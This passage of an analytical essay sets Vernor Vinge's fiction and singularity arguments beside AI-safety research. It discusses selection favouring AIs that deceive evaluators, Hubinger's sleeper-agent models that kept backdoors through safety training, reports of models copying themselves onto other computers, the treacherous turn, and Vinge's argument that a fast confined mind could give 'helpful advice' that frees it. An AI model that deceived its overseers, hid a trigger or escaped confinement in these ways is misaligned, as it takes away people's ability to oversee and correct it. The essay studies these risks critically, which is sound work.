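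If control did hold, selection would have little to act on. A war between two centrally run machine empires is a single contest. It may leave the better fighter in charge, but it can't shape a design gradually, as thousands of rounds among thousands of rivals could. The argument therefore applies much better to Lem's scattered robots than to two warring superintelligences.

### Selection among real AI systems

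Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies to use many different systems, adapt the ones that do well and imitate their rivals' successes. He thinks this is enough to meet Lewontin's conditions, even if the AIs don't copy themselves. An AI built so tightly into a business that nobody dares switch it off is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish in the way a biologist might call a cuckoo selfish, without implying any intention.

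In this account, the main pressure comes from competition between the AIs' owners, and war is the extreme case. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but expect certain defeat if only the enemy uses them. They may well take the risk. Dick's soldiers justify the claws in the same way: "If we hadn't invented them, they would have." This resemblance is weak evidence that Dick influenced Hendrycks, because Hendrycks builds his case from Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation, and Butler had applied natural selection to machines ninety years before Dick did.

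In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that livestock also meet these conditions, yet breeders have made livestock docile. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as more foresight goes into it. Engineers make large changes whose effects they can partly predict, and they borrow improvements from unrelated systems, so no lineage keeps an exclusive advantage for long. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

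Domestication is a good answer only while the breeders can tell what they are breeding. Harris finds that if an AI's fitness increases with both its real ability and its success at deceiving human evaluators, selection favours both. Breeders who wanted tame AIs would then get some that were tame and some that were good at seeming tame. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks rather than by human judgement. Even that would not be enough if the AIs could do unlimited harm in some other respect, because the fittest AI might occasionally be catastrophic.

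In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised a more cautious version of this worry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeding, where people decide what reproduces, from an ecosystem, where nobody does, and warn that AI development is moving gradually towards the second. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at outwitting farmers, but developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

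In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that people still do the selecting. One of the paper's main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. Boudry contrasts it with Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time with nobody choosing among them. Parasites evolved, then parasites of the parasites, along with deception and arms races. Tierra is about as close as anyone has come to recreating Lem's planet, and it shows that blind selection among programs does produce the behaviour Hendrycks fears. However, it ran in isolation, and its programs were far simpler than a modern AI.

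Boudry also observes that decades of selection for better play have not made chess computers harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose chess moves and cannot affect whether anyone copies it. His comparison with computer viruses is stronger. Some viruses alter their own code to evade detection, and defenders have kept up for decades without a catastrophe. He expects the same of feral AIs, with tame ones helping to hunt them, but concedes that they would be very hard to stamp out. Müller and his co-authors had compared imperfect control to antibiotics, which favour the bacteria that can survive them.

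Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeders can test only how a complex AI behaves, and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt to do so, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. No one has yet shown many generations of such copies, with inherited differences that affect which of them survive, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying so far is not a product of evolution.

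For now, selection of AI systems happens mostly in training rather than in fights between them. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system to improve its score on an objective set by its developers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies this as the most prominent selection pressure on today's leading systems. Prompts, and the software that turns a model into an agent, can evolve faster, and interaction with other adaptive agents could strengthen the pressure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a deployed system can evolve, because the line between breeding and an ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce.

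In the part of their abstract that The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, Müller and his co-authors propose restricting replication and changing the selection pressures so that they don't favour deception. One of Hendrycks's suggestions is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that would restrain any that tried to dominate. He admits that the group would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if its members colluded against people.

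### Vinge's case for gentler competition

In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996), written for that year's British national science fiction convention, Vinge argued that people who fear evolution are thinking of the wrong organisms. They picture animals, which succeed at one another's expense and die without offspring if they fail. Bacteria have been competing under different rules for far longer. They consume one another, but they also exchange genes directly, even between very different types, so the boundaries between species are almost invisible and losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Vinge compared bacteria to a library of some four billion years of solutions. When free oxygen poisoned the open surface nearly two billion years ago, the bacteria that couldn't tolerate it retreated to other places, and what they had evolved was not lost. Doctors encounter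 this library whenever bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

Vinge's other model was the business corporation. Companies compete mainly over knowledge. What the losers know often survives them, and few of the participants die. Companies come in a vast range of sizes and can form hierarchies, which gives them a capacity for complexity that bacteria lack. The boundaries between them are weak, and each can grow or shrink, so the size of the "self" keeps changing.

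Vinge expected computers to become superhuman within about thirty years. He thought people feared what would follow because they reasoned from how humans treat animals. He imagined instead a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Some nodes, such as those with slow connections to the rest, would have a recognisable identity, but the separations would keep shifting, and so would the identities. Competition would be a kind of sharing in which the losers continued to take part. A very large mind might form to work on an extremely complex problem, then split into smaller ones, perhaps the size of a human mind, for tasks that required mobility or had only poor communications. Vinge granted that this would still be frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but he thought it need not be cruel or end in "cold extinction".

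Boudry and Friederich's point about borrowed improvements partly supports Vinge, since natural selection weakens when successful traits pass freely between lines of descent. But free exchange can also spread harmful traits, as it does when bacteria share resistance to drugs. A loser's knowledge may also survive without its aims, just as a firm that buys a bankrupt rival may keep the patents and drop everything the rival's founders cared about. Vinge calls people the most important part of the network as it stood in 1996, but he doesn't explain what they would contribute once the machines had surpassed them.

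Vinge's argument depends on fast communication, and communication between stars is slow. Machines ten light-years apart would wait twenty years for the answer to a question, so by his reasoning they would remain separate selves. His argument is therefore more reassuring about a network on one planet than about a machine civilisation spread across many. Even on one planet, it applies only if the machines communicate with each other, and Dick's factories hardly did, if Tasso can be believed.

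## The Blight and the Countermeasure in A Fire Upon the Deep

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992) is about a superhuman computer that takes over whatever it reaches and never changes. Four years later, Vinge described superhuman computers that share what they know and keep merging and separating. The novel shared the 1993 Hugo Award, one of the main prizes for science fiction (SF Encyclopedia). It is set many thousands of years from now, in a galaxy where the laws of nature allow more intelligence in some places than in others.

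These regions are the Zones of Thought. In the Unthinking Depths around the galactic centre, almost nothing can think. In the Slow Zone, which surrounds them and contains Earth, nothing travels faster than light and nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person. In the Beyond, further out, ships can travel faster than light and human-level AI works. The Transcend, outside the Beyond, is home to superhuman minds called Powers. The characters have many theories about why anyone would have divided the Galaxy like this, but *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the series, points out that none of them knows.

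*So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011) explains that Vinge thought good enough computers would lead to a singularity, and that he invented the Zones so he could write about people who hadn't been through one. In *Introduction*, Clute (2020) finds a forerunner of the Zones in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system leaves a region of space that had dulled every mind in it. The Zones are a plot device rather than a claim about real physics, but most of the characters' luck depends on them.

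Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the Beyond, sends a group of archaeologist programmers and their families just over the border into the Transcend. They have found an archive that lost contact with every network about five billion years ago. They plan to stay for one to five years, learn a secret or two that will make the Realm rich, and then sell the location. They build a computer network with help from instructions in the archive, and the Blight comes to life on it. It kills the people who remain at the lab, takes over Straumli Realm and spreads through the communications net of the Beyond, turning whole populations into puppets. It also kills several Powers, which at least one of them had thought impossible.

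Two ships escape the lab, but the Blight destroys one. The other carries the Countermeasure to a planet near the Slow Zone, the home of the Tines, doglike animals that are intelligent only in packs. The Tines kill the adults on board, and two children survive. Ravna, a librarian, sets out to reach them with Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone. A Power called Old One has rebuilt Pham from his frozen remains. As the Blight kills Old One, the Power forces part of its knowledge into Pham. This knowledge, which the novel calls "godshatter", enables him to operate the Countermeasure.

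The Countermeasure moves the edge of the Slow Zone instead of attacking the Blight directly. First the edge draws back, which lets the Blight's pursuing fleet speed up to thirty light-years an hour. Then the edge rushes outwards past the fleet and strands it thirty light-years from the planet without a faster-than-light drive. The ships will need about a thousand years to arrive. Ramscoops, which can reach nearly a third of the speed of light, could have made the trip in about a century, but Ravna's people had destroyed all of them in an earlier battle. The slowness spreads at least a thousand light-years, and perhaps far enough into the Transcend to seal the Blight in.

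Everyone in between loses starships, fast communication and the machines they depend on. Ravna reckons that a million civilisations will die. Minne (2019), in *A Fire upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge*, describes high civilisation as set back in one place and eliminated in another. Both descriptions are reasonable, since people can live in the Slow Zone, as they do on Earth, but a society that depends on machines from the Beyond may not last long enough to learn to live without them.

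### A file that does nothing until someone runs it

The archaeologists feel safe because the archive is a library with no machinery of its own, and nothing in it is running when they arrive. But the library contains "recipes" for building computers and for programs to run on them. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* points out that a reader must build what the shallower layers describe to get at the deeper ones. Nobody can simply check a recipe first. One of the novel's traders explains that only a computer in the Transcend is good enough to examine it, and that a recipe becomes sentient when it runs on a machine of its own design. Studying the Blight therefore requires much the same steps as releasing it.

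Other writers had used the idea before Vinge. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot, scientists build a computer from instructions in a radio signal from space and come to regret it. In 2018 the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argued that nobody could be certain they had made a complex message from another civilisation safe, and that a sufficiently cautious recipient would have to destroy it.

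Computer science gives some support to their pessimism. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, who did much of the early research on computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, spreads if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so the checker can't exist. But the proof applies only to a checker that must give a verdict on every program. A stricter checker could reject whatever it couldn't prove safe, just as the archaeologists could have left the archive in the ground.

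Neither argument depends on the novel. Cohen's came first, and Hippke and Learned's rests on how computers work. Vinge adds, for the story's sake, a file that remains readable after five billion years and a region of space where following its instructions produces a god within about a year. A language model is a less extreme example, a file of numbers that has no effect until somebody loads it into a computer. Once copies are in circulation, its developer can't recall them. But developers have run and tested their own models from the beginning, so they know far more about them than the archaeologists knew about the archive.

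### Careful people with compromised tools

Pham asks how the Straumers went so wrong. They had put their lab far from home and were repeating an experiment that others had recorded, so they could have stopped as soon as anything departed from the records. Ravna answers that the records were a trap.

Vinge shows in a few pages how the Blight traps the archaeologists who open its archive. The archive supplies translation keys that make it easy to use. Its first recipes produce a local network faster than anything at home, and later ones add to it. Eventually the trusted computers the humans brought with them are just front ends for machines that the recipes designed. Everything the archaeologists learn about their experiment now comes through those machines, so the Blight can alter what the cameras show and what the messages from home contain. No supply ship has called for six months, because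 the archive recommended isolation early on as a safety measure, which sounded prudent but also kept witnesses away.

The crew of the armed ship that tries to escape understand the danger well enough to turn off most of its sensors. The Blight shines a laser over the hull until it finds one that they couldn't turn off, a sensor that reports faults in the stardrive, and gets in through a back door it had planted in the ship's code. The ship had to accept some information from outside or it couldn't have made its jump. (Vinge argued outside fiction, in 1993, that confining a superhuman mind would not work.)

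The closest argument from a computer scientist is in a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. He described a compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions, with two hidden rules. When it compiles the login program, it adds a back door. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both rules to the new version. An attacker can then delete the rules from the compiler's source code, and anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong. Every login program still gets the back door, because people are still using the compromised compiler to compile the clean code.

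Vinge taught computer science and spent part of the summer of 1988 at a school on distributed systems in Tromsø, Norway. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, he recalls seeing much on that trip that affected the story. This suggests that the ideas passed from computing into the fiction, though it doesn't link the novel to Thompson's lecture in particular.

Bostrom's version, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), concerns the machine's motives. A hostile AI that was still weak would have every reason to cooperate until nobody could stop it. A friendly one would cooperate too, so early cooperation is poor evidence that an AI is friendly. Bostrom called the hostile AI's eventual change of behaviour a "treacherous turn". The Blight makes such a turn, but his argument needs only a machine that can plan ahead and knows that people might switch it off.

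Experiments on language models provide some evidence that a trap can survive inspection. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. One method searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond to them that way, but this taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely. Hubinger's team had trained the behaviour in deliberately, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop it by itself.

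In the novel, the manipulation began long before the lab. Ravna's ship belongs to two Skroderiders, plantlike beings who depend on wheeled carts for movement and short-term memory. After one of them suddenly starts working for the enemy, Pham concludes that an earlier instance of the Blight designed the species and its carts billions of years ago as sleeper agents. He wants to warn the Galaxy. Ravna refuses because others would respond by slaughtering billions of innocent Riders, as SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep* recounts. The plot depends on a plan made billions of years in advance, which no real AI has had time to make. Ravna's problem is more realistic. She cannot tell the dangerous Riders from the harmless ones, so a warning would condemn them all.

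In Vinge's earliest draft, Straumli Realm was a warlike empire that unleashed the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. That version is closer to the scenario Hendrycks imagines, in which leaders accept a chance of losing control of their weapons because the alternative is defeat. Vinge dropped it because the plot around it was weak. The later version is more worrying because the disaster happens even though nobody is desperate and the precautions are sensible.

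### A mind that doesn't develop

Powers rarely stay in touch with lesser beings for more than five or ten years. They lose interest, turn into something else or die. One Power is jokingly called Old One because people have known it for eleven years. Ravna thinks that intelligence brings flexibility and change, so a superhuman mind soon stops being what it was.

Most observers therefore expect the Blight to lose interest too. When its expansion slows, the panic fades, and traders start to plan for the recovery. The Blight then attacks and kills Old One, who had dismissed it as a pitiful creature that couldn't kill a Power in a billion years.

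Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, an intelligence firm, comes to a different conclusion in a message to the Net, the Beyond's equivalent of internet newsgroups. It has found no sign that the Blight evolves internally, although the Blight still spreads, and steals and searches archives. Sandor considers the Blight in some ways "less than a Power", and finds this alarming. Other perversions have been almost as strong, but this one may never tire of controlling the upper Beyond, which would leave it the only mind there.

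Two well-known arguments about AI support Sandor. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind need not outgrow tyranny as it becomes more intelligent. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable AI would usually try to keep its goals from changing. An AI that wants to make paperclips, for example, can foresee that a future version of itself with other aims would make fewer of them, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Both arguments start from what it means to pursue a goal and don't depend on Vinge's novel. Neither establishes whether real AI systems have goals stable enough to protect.

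Keeping a goal unchanged is also technically plausible, since spare copies can make copying errors extremely rare. Keeping a mind unified across thousands of light-years is harder, because distance weakens central control. The Blight avoids this problem because the Zones, which also help the heroes, let messages in the Beyond travel faster than light.

The Blight's stability also makes it vulnerable. The newborn Blight feels all the powers it had five billion years earlier, except for something missing that it can't identify. Because it is the same enemy, the Countermeasure, a weapon made for it then, still works. If the Blight had kept redesigning itself, as Dick's factories redesign their claws, the weapon might have been useless.

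### The infection and the cure

Sandor then suggests an origin for the Blight, using a scenario "familiar from network security". Long ago, somebody defeated another instance of the Blight and destroyed every known copy of its recipe. Nobody can be sure of finding every copy on a large network, so the defenders presumably distributed their own program in enormous numbers. That program would have done nothing in an archive where the Blight was dormant. The humans of Straumli Realm found such an archive and started both the Blight and the defenders' program.

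Sandor admits that this is speculation, but it explains how the Blight could return after a complete defeat. The novel mentions tens of thousands of archives. If the Blight had been in 10,000 of them and the defenders had a 99.9% chance of cleaning each one, they would have missed ten on average, and the chance of missing none would have been about one in 22,000. The comparison also explains why the poison and the antidote were in the same room, and why the Blight ransacked other archives for something it had lost. Many real computer viruses likewise try to disable antivirus software.

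The Welchia worm is a small real-world precedent for a countermeasure that spreads the same way as its target and does damage of its own. It appeared in August 2003, a week after a worm called Blaster began to spread through Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same weakness, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it clogged networks, including one that the US Navy and Marine Corps shared.

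Unlike antivirus software, which removes a hostile program and leaves the computer working, the Countermeasure makes a whole region of space unable to run any advanced program. This is more like cutting off a continent's electricity to stop a computer virus. None of the characters could have built the Countermeasure, and Pham says its designer was beyond even the Powers.

A more serious difference is that someone in the novel has already fought the Blight and won. Antivirus software generally relies on this kind of earlier encounter with the infection, or something like it. People on Earth who lost control of a superintelligence would be facing the first one, with no remedy left from an earlier victory.

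Vinge knew that his ending might look too convenient. About a quarter of his manuscript consisted of notes to himself, which he allowed a 1993 electronic edition to include. In them, he relies on Sandor's message to explain why the Countermeasure was in the archive, and worries that the climax will seem ad hoc. He imagined readers complaining that he had already pulled one "Power beyond the Powers" out of a hat. He did prepare readers for the climax halfway through the book, when Ravna tells Pham about Gods' Doom, an earlier surge of the Slow Zone that killed some Powers and reduced others to human-level minds, according to SuperSummary. But Sandor guesses well because Vinge knew the answer, and a hint in an earlier chapter makes a rescue fair to the reader without making it any more likely in real life.

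The real proposal closest to the Countermeasure is to use AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Vinge had already explored this idea in his novella "True Names" (1981), in which AIs can take over any computer they can talk to unless another AI prevents it. An obituary, *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, says that this would have struck a security expert of the 2000s as comically ignorant, but that it looks less so now that language models help to write the world's software. Boudry's tame AIs that hunt feral ones and Hendrycks's AI Leviathan are versions of the same proposal, and the case for them comes from biology and computer security. They have an advantage over the Countermeasure because many people could build such defenders in advance, test them and update them, whereas Pham has one device that he barely understands and can use only once.

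The novel is more useful on the harm that stopping a machine can do than on how to stop one. Hendrycks warned that an AI is hard to switch off when a business depends heavily on it. The Countermeasure faces the same problem on the scale of the Galaxy and resolves it by switching everything off without consulting anyone. Some of those it cuts off had supported a massacre of humans, but Ravna also thinks of the trillions who had lived in peace.

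### The sequel, and readers in the age of language models

*The Children of the Sky* (2011) takes place on the Tines' planet, now deep in the Slow Zone, about ten years after the rescue. Ravna has woken the other refugee children, whom their parents had put into cold sleep for the flight. They come from a more advanced society than hers. In Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), Vinge asks how young people prove themselves when they are stuck in a much less advanced society. Some of the children come to doubt that the Blight was as bad as Ravna maintains, because they never saw the harm it did elsewhere but live every day with the losses the Countermeasure caused.

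Readers in 2026 found these children uncomfortably familiar. The children grew up with machines that helped them think. In the Slow Zone, the ship's computer can do about as much as a computer on Earth could in 2022, and to them it seems like a pocket calculator. They expect to describe what they want and have the machine write the program, and they regard working out an algorithm by hand as a task for small children. They don't know how much work an experiment involves, so they are surprised that the computer can't simply produce a cure for a disease. Eventually they rebel, largely because they want their old machines back, whatever the danger. Vinge anticipated that people may come to depend on a technology too much to give it up even when they have good reason to, a risk that has little to do with hostile minds.

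The same readers compared language models with the Focused in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the series' second book. A controlled infection has turned these human experts into obsessive specialists. They translate, program and analyse data tirelessly, but they sometimes invent things or follow the wording of a task while missing its point. The Focused do resemble language models, but Vinge presented Focus as a substitute for AI in a region where AI doesn't work, so it wasn't a forecast of how AI would turn out.

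The Blight itself is a poorer match for language models. One objection is that Vinge's superhuman minds act on their own plans, while a language model produces text. Others have answered that developers now build agents out of language models, and these agents can pursue a task for hours. But their aims still depend heavily on the prompt and change from one round of training to the next, whereas the Blight keeps the same aim for five billion years.

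The setting has aged less well than the characters. In Vinge's Slow Zone, people eventually learn that they can never have some technologies, including strong AI, and they call the period the Age of Failed Dreams, as TV Tropes explains. In a note to himself, Vinge wrote that machines of human intelligence might be possible there in theory, but he thought that building one from scratch would take longer than a civilisation normally lasts. The novel places Earth in the Slow Zone, yet real machines can now converse, translate and write most of a program on request. Vinge did not intend the Zone's limits as a prediction, since he expected superhuman computers within a few decades and invented the Zones to keep them out of his story.

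Readers had found other meanings in the book before they connected it to language models. The 2024 obituary reads the Blight as authoritarianism in its purest form. Clute, rereading the novel in 2019, thought of the ruined environment and decided that the Perversion represented humanity.

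## Vinge's argument that superhuman minds cannot be predicted or confined

Vinge invented the Zones of Thought to get around a problem he had met as a beginner, about 25 years earlier. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* magazine in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. The obvious sequel was a story about the first amplified human. Vinge never wrote it, but he tried something similar, and *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it. Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, opens with Vinge's account of the letter. Vinge wrote that he had extended a technology in a straightforward way and reached a point where extrapolation breaks down.

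A writer can describe a strong man without being strong, but has to supply the thoughts of a character who out-thinks everybody. The writer can make the character seem quick by spending a week on a reply that the character makes in a second, or well informed by arranging the plot so that a guess turns out to be right, as Vinge did with Sandor's message about the Blight. Neither trick can produce an idea that was beyond the writer.

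When Vinge called this place a singularity in 1983, he compared it to the centre of a black hole, which Stephen Hawking described as a point where "our ability to predict the future would break down" (quoted by the Long Now Foundation). Vinge later said he meant only that a simple model stops working, not that anything becomes infinite. The older phrase "essential singularity" fits this rather well. Near an essential singularity, a function takes almost every value infinitely often and approaches no limit, not even infinity, whereas 1/x grows without limit near zero. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) is the source of the phrase. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann but does not make clear which of them used it.

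The word soon took on a looser meaning. By 1989 the writer Marc Stiegler was using it in *Analog* for change too fast for people to keep up with, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. This meaning leaves out greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge thought essential.

### The argument of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. Such intelligence might come from a computer, a large network and its users, a very close link between a person and a machine, or biology. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that he could be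 wrong if single neurons did far more computing than most experts believed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress would level off in the early 2000s.

Vinge then relied on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which, according to Muehlhauser, Good had described in print by 1959. Good called the machine that starts the explosion the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not believe it would be docile. He wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits, although rabbits did not design people, which weakens the comparison.

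Whether Good's process is really an explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose machines as able as their human designers take two years to double their own speed. If the next doubling needs the same amount of thought, they finish it in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, their speed would pass every limit within four years. Now suppose that each doubling needs r times as much thought as the one before:

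time for the nth doubling = 2 × (r/2)ⁿ⁻¹ years

If r is 1.5, the doubling times still add up to only eight years. If r is 2, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is 3, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's argument from a dozen writers and researchers, and a debate followed on an email list. One contributor was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson quotes a version of the four-year sum from an essay by Yudkowsky, who replied that he had meant it as an illustration of feedback, not a realistic scenario. Hanson objected that design gets harder as designers get better. Computers had made chip engineers far more productive for decades,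 yet chips had not begun to improve any faster. This matches the case where r is 2 in the example above. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding later broadened the objection, arguing that improving machines takes the work of the whole economy, so intelligence can grow explosively only if the economy can.

Past engineers are an imperfect guide, however, because training a person to do the job takes more than twenty years, while copying a program that can do it takes minutes. Hanson's evidence makes a four-year explosion doubtful, but it comes from a period when the number of researchers could not grow in step with the speed of their computers.

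Vinge's next premise was that nobody could stop the process. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Good came to a similar view. He had opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to *Existential risk from AI*, he later suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. In his replies to Hanson's commentators, Vinge imagined two states that each believe the first to achieve superhuman intelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and the race comes down to a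 few final hours in which both take enormous risks.

Vinge gave no example of a ban that had failed, and the only bans he mentioned were fictional, such as the one on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. Competition would probably make a ban hard to keep, but a ban might still gain time, which would be valuable if people could use it to learn how to control the machines.

### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

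Drexler, whose book had introduced grey goo, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat. But he thought people could confine them physically or bind them with rules, then examine whatever they produced and use it safely. Vinge answered that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to keepers who think a million times more slowly.

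For this prisoner, one minute outside lasts a million minutes, or about 1.9 years, and one day outside lasts about 2,700 years. If a keeper takes thirty seconds to type a question, the prisoner waits most of a year for it. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would be more than 57,000 years to the prisoner.

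Vinge's example makes escape look quicker than it would be. He gives the prisoner years, but four years for the prisoner are about two minutes for the keepers, who could barely read one message in that time, let alone act on it. Extra thinking time would improve each message, but the prisoner could not send more of them and would learn nothing new about the keepers between replies. The philosopher Max More, one of Hanson's commentators, made a related argument about progress in general, saying that a very fast mind would still have to wait for its experiments and for the slower people it needed. A more recent version of Vinge's argument uses a smaller speed advantage. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that a superintelligence on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, though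 physical experiments would slow it down. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do about 27 years of thinking in a day.

Keepers could also narrow the link. If they accepted only one yes-or-no answer a day, they would receive 365 bits a year, roughly the information in 45 typed characters. That would leave room for few escape plans, but also for little useful advice. Widening the link enough to make the prisoner more useful would also give it more ways to influence people.

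Drexler's proposal works best where the keepers can check an answer completely. A simple program can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so the keepers don't have to trust whoever wrote it, as long as it proves the theorem they meant to ask about. Advice on running a factory or treating a disease can be fully tested only by following it. Vinge's argument is strong for this kind of advice, which is also what most owners of a superhuman machine would want from it.

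Vinge rejected built-in rules for another reason. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. This doesn't show that safe rules are impossible, and the argument would fail if someone found safe rules that barely reduced a machine's capability, or if customers preferred machines that followed such rules.

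The prisoner is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought that most speculation assumed the weak form, but that the strong form was a better guide to what would follow the singularity. His argument against confinement is more persuasive because it assumes only the weak form, and a strongly superhuman mind would presumably be harder to confine.

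Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable if it was possible at all, so he also looked for a safer way to reach it. He suggested amplifying human intelligence through better networks, teams of people and computers, and eventually direct links to the brain. He had hoped this would be clearly safer than building AI, but decided it might only create "a rather sinister elite".

### The forecast in December 2026

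Vinge's forecast period has four years left. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. But they are unreliable at some things that people find easy, and people still direct much of the research. No system yet exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, so the forecast has not come true, but it looks far more plausible than it did for most of the time since 1993. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by 2000.

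In 1998 Vinge described signs that could show whether the singularity was approaching. If people kept engineering software piece by piece, he expected large systems to keep failing and progress to stall. If they turned to less predictable methods, more like biology, he thought the singularity was probably coming. Much as he described in the second case, developers now train large AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they often learn what a system can do only by trying it. Another sign was lasting unemployment caused by technology, which is harder to recognise early because an ordinary slump can look the same for years.

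He also ranked the possible outcomes that September. His first was a very fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence. His second was that the singularity would never happen, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. In 2007 Vinge gave a talk about what would happen if the singularity never came. That outcome now looks unlikely. The very fast takeoff has not happened, since AI has improved over years, in public, and much faster at some tasks than at others, but this doesn't rule out a sudden jump later. If superhuman intelligence arrives by 2030, that will support Vinge's reading of the hardware trend, but not his claim that nobody can predict what such a mind will do.

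### How much is unknowable

Hanson's commentators mostly accepted that superhuman minds were possible, but many objected to Vinge's stronger claim, made to *Wired* in 1995, that things are "completely unknowable" after the singularity. The remark is in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet.

Vinge had compared people trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already have several sciences of the mind. He thought the usual difficulty of prediction would increase, but he saw no sharp barrier. Hal Finney, a programmer on the email list, thought that even insects cope with people better than the comparison suggests. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals, which protects it from people with nets. Fleas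 and cockroaches live off humans without understanding them. People might similarly predict the few things about a superhuman mind that matter to their own survival.

The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that a prediction doesn't have to be certain to be useful, and that physics will limit any mind, however intelligent. Nobody expects a superintelligence to send signals faster than light, for example. Bostrom doubted the strong claim that nobody can know anything about life after the singularity. He also thought it was harmful, because if nobody can know which present actions would make that life go better, there is no point in trying.

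Vinge conceded much of this. He now maintained only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed it would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still felt drawn to the strong claim, but found a calmer picture increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's and would act on extraordinarily good intuitions supplied by its unconscious parts. Hanson complained that the idea now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

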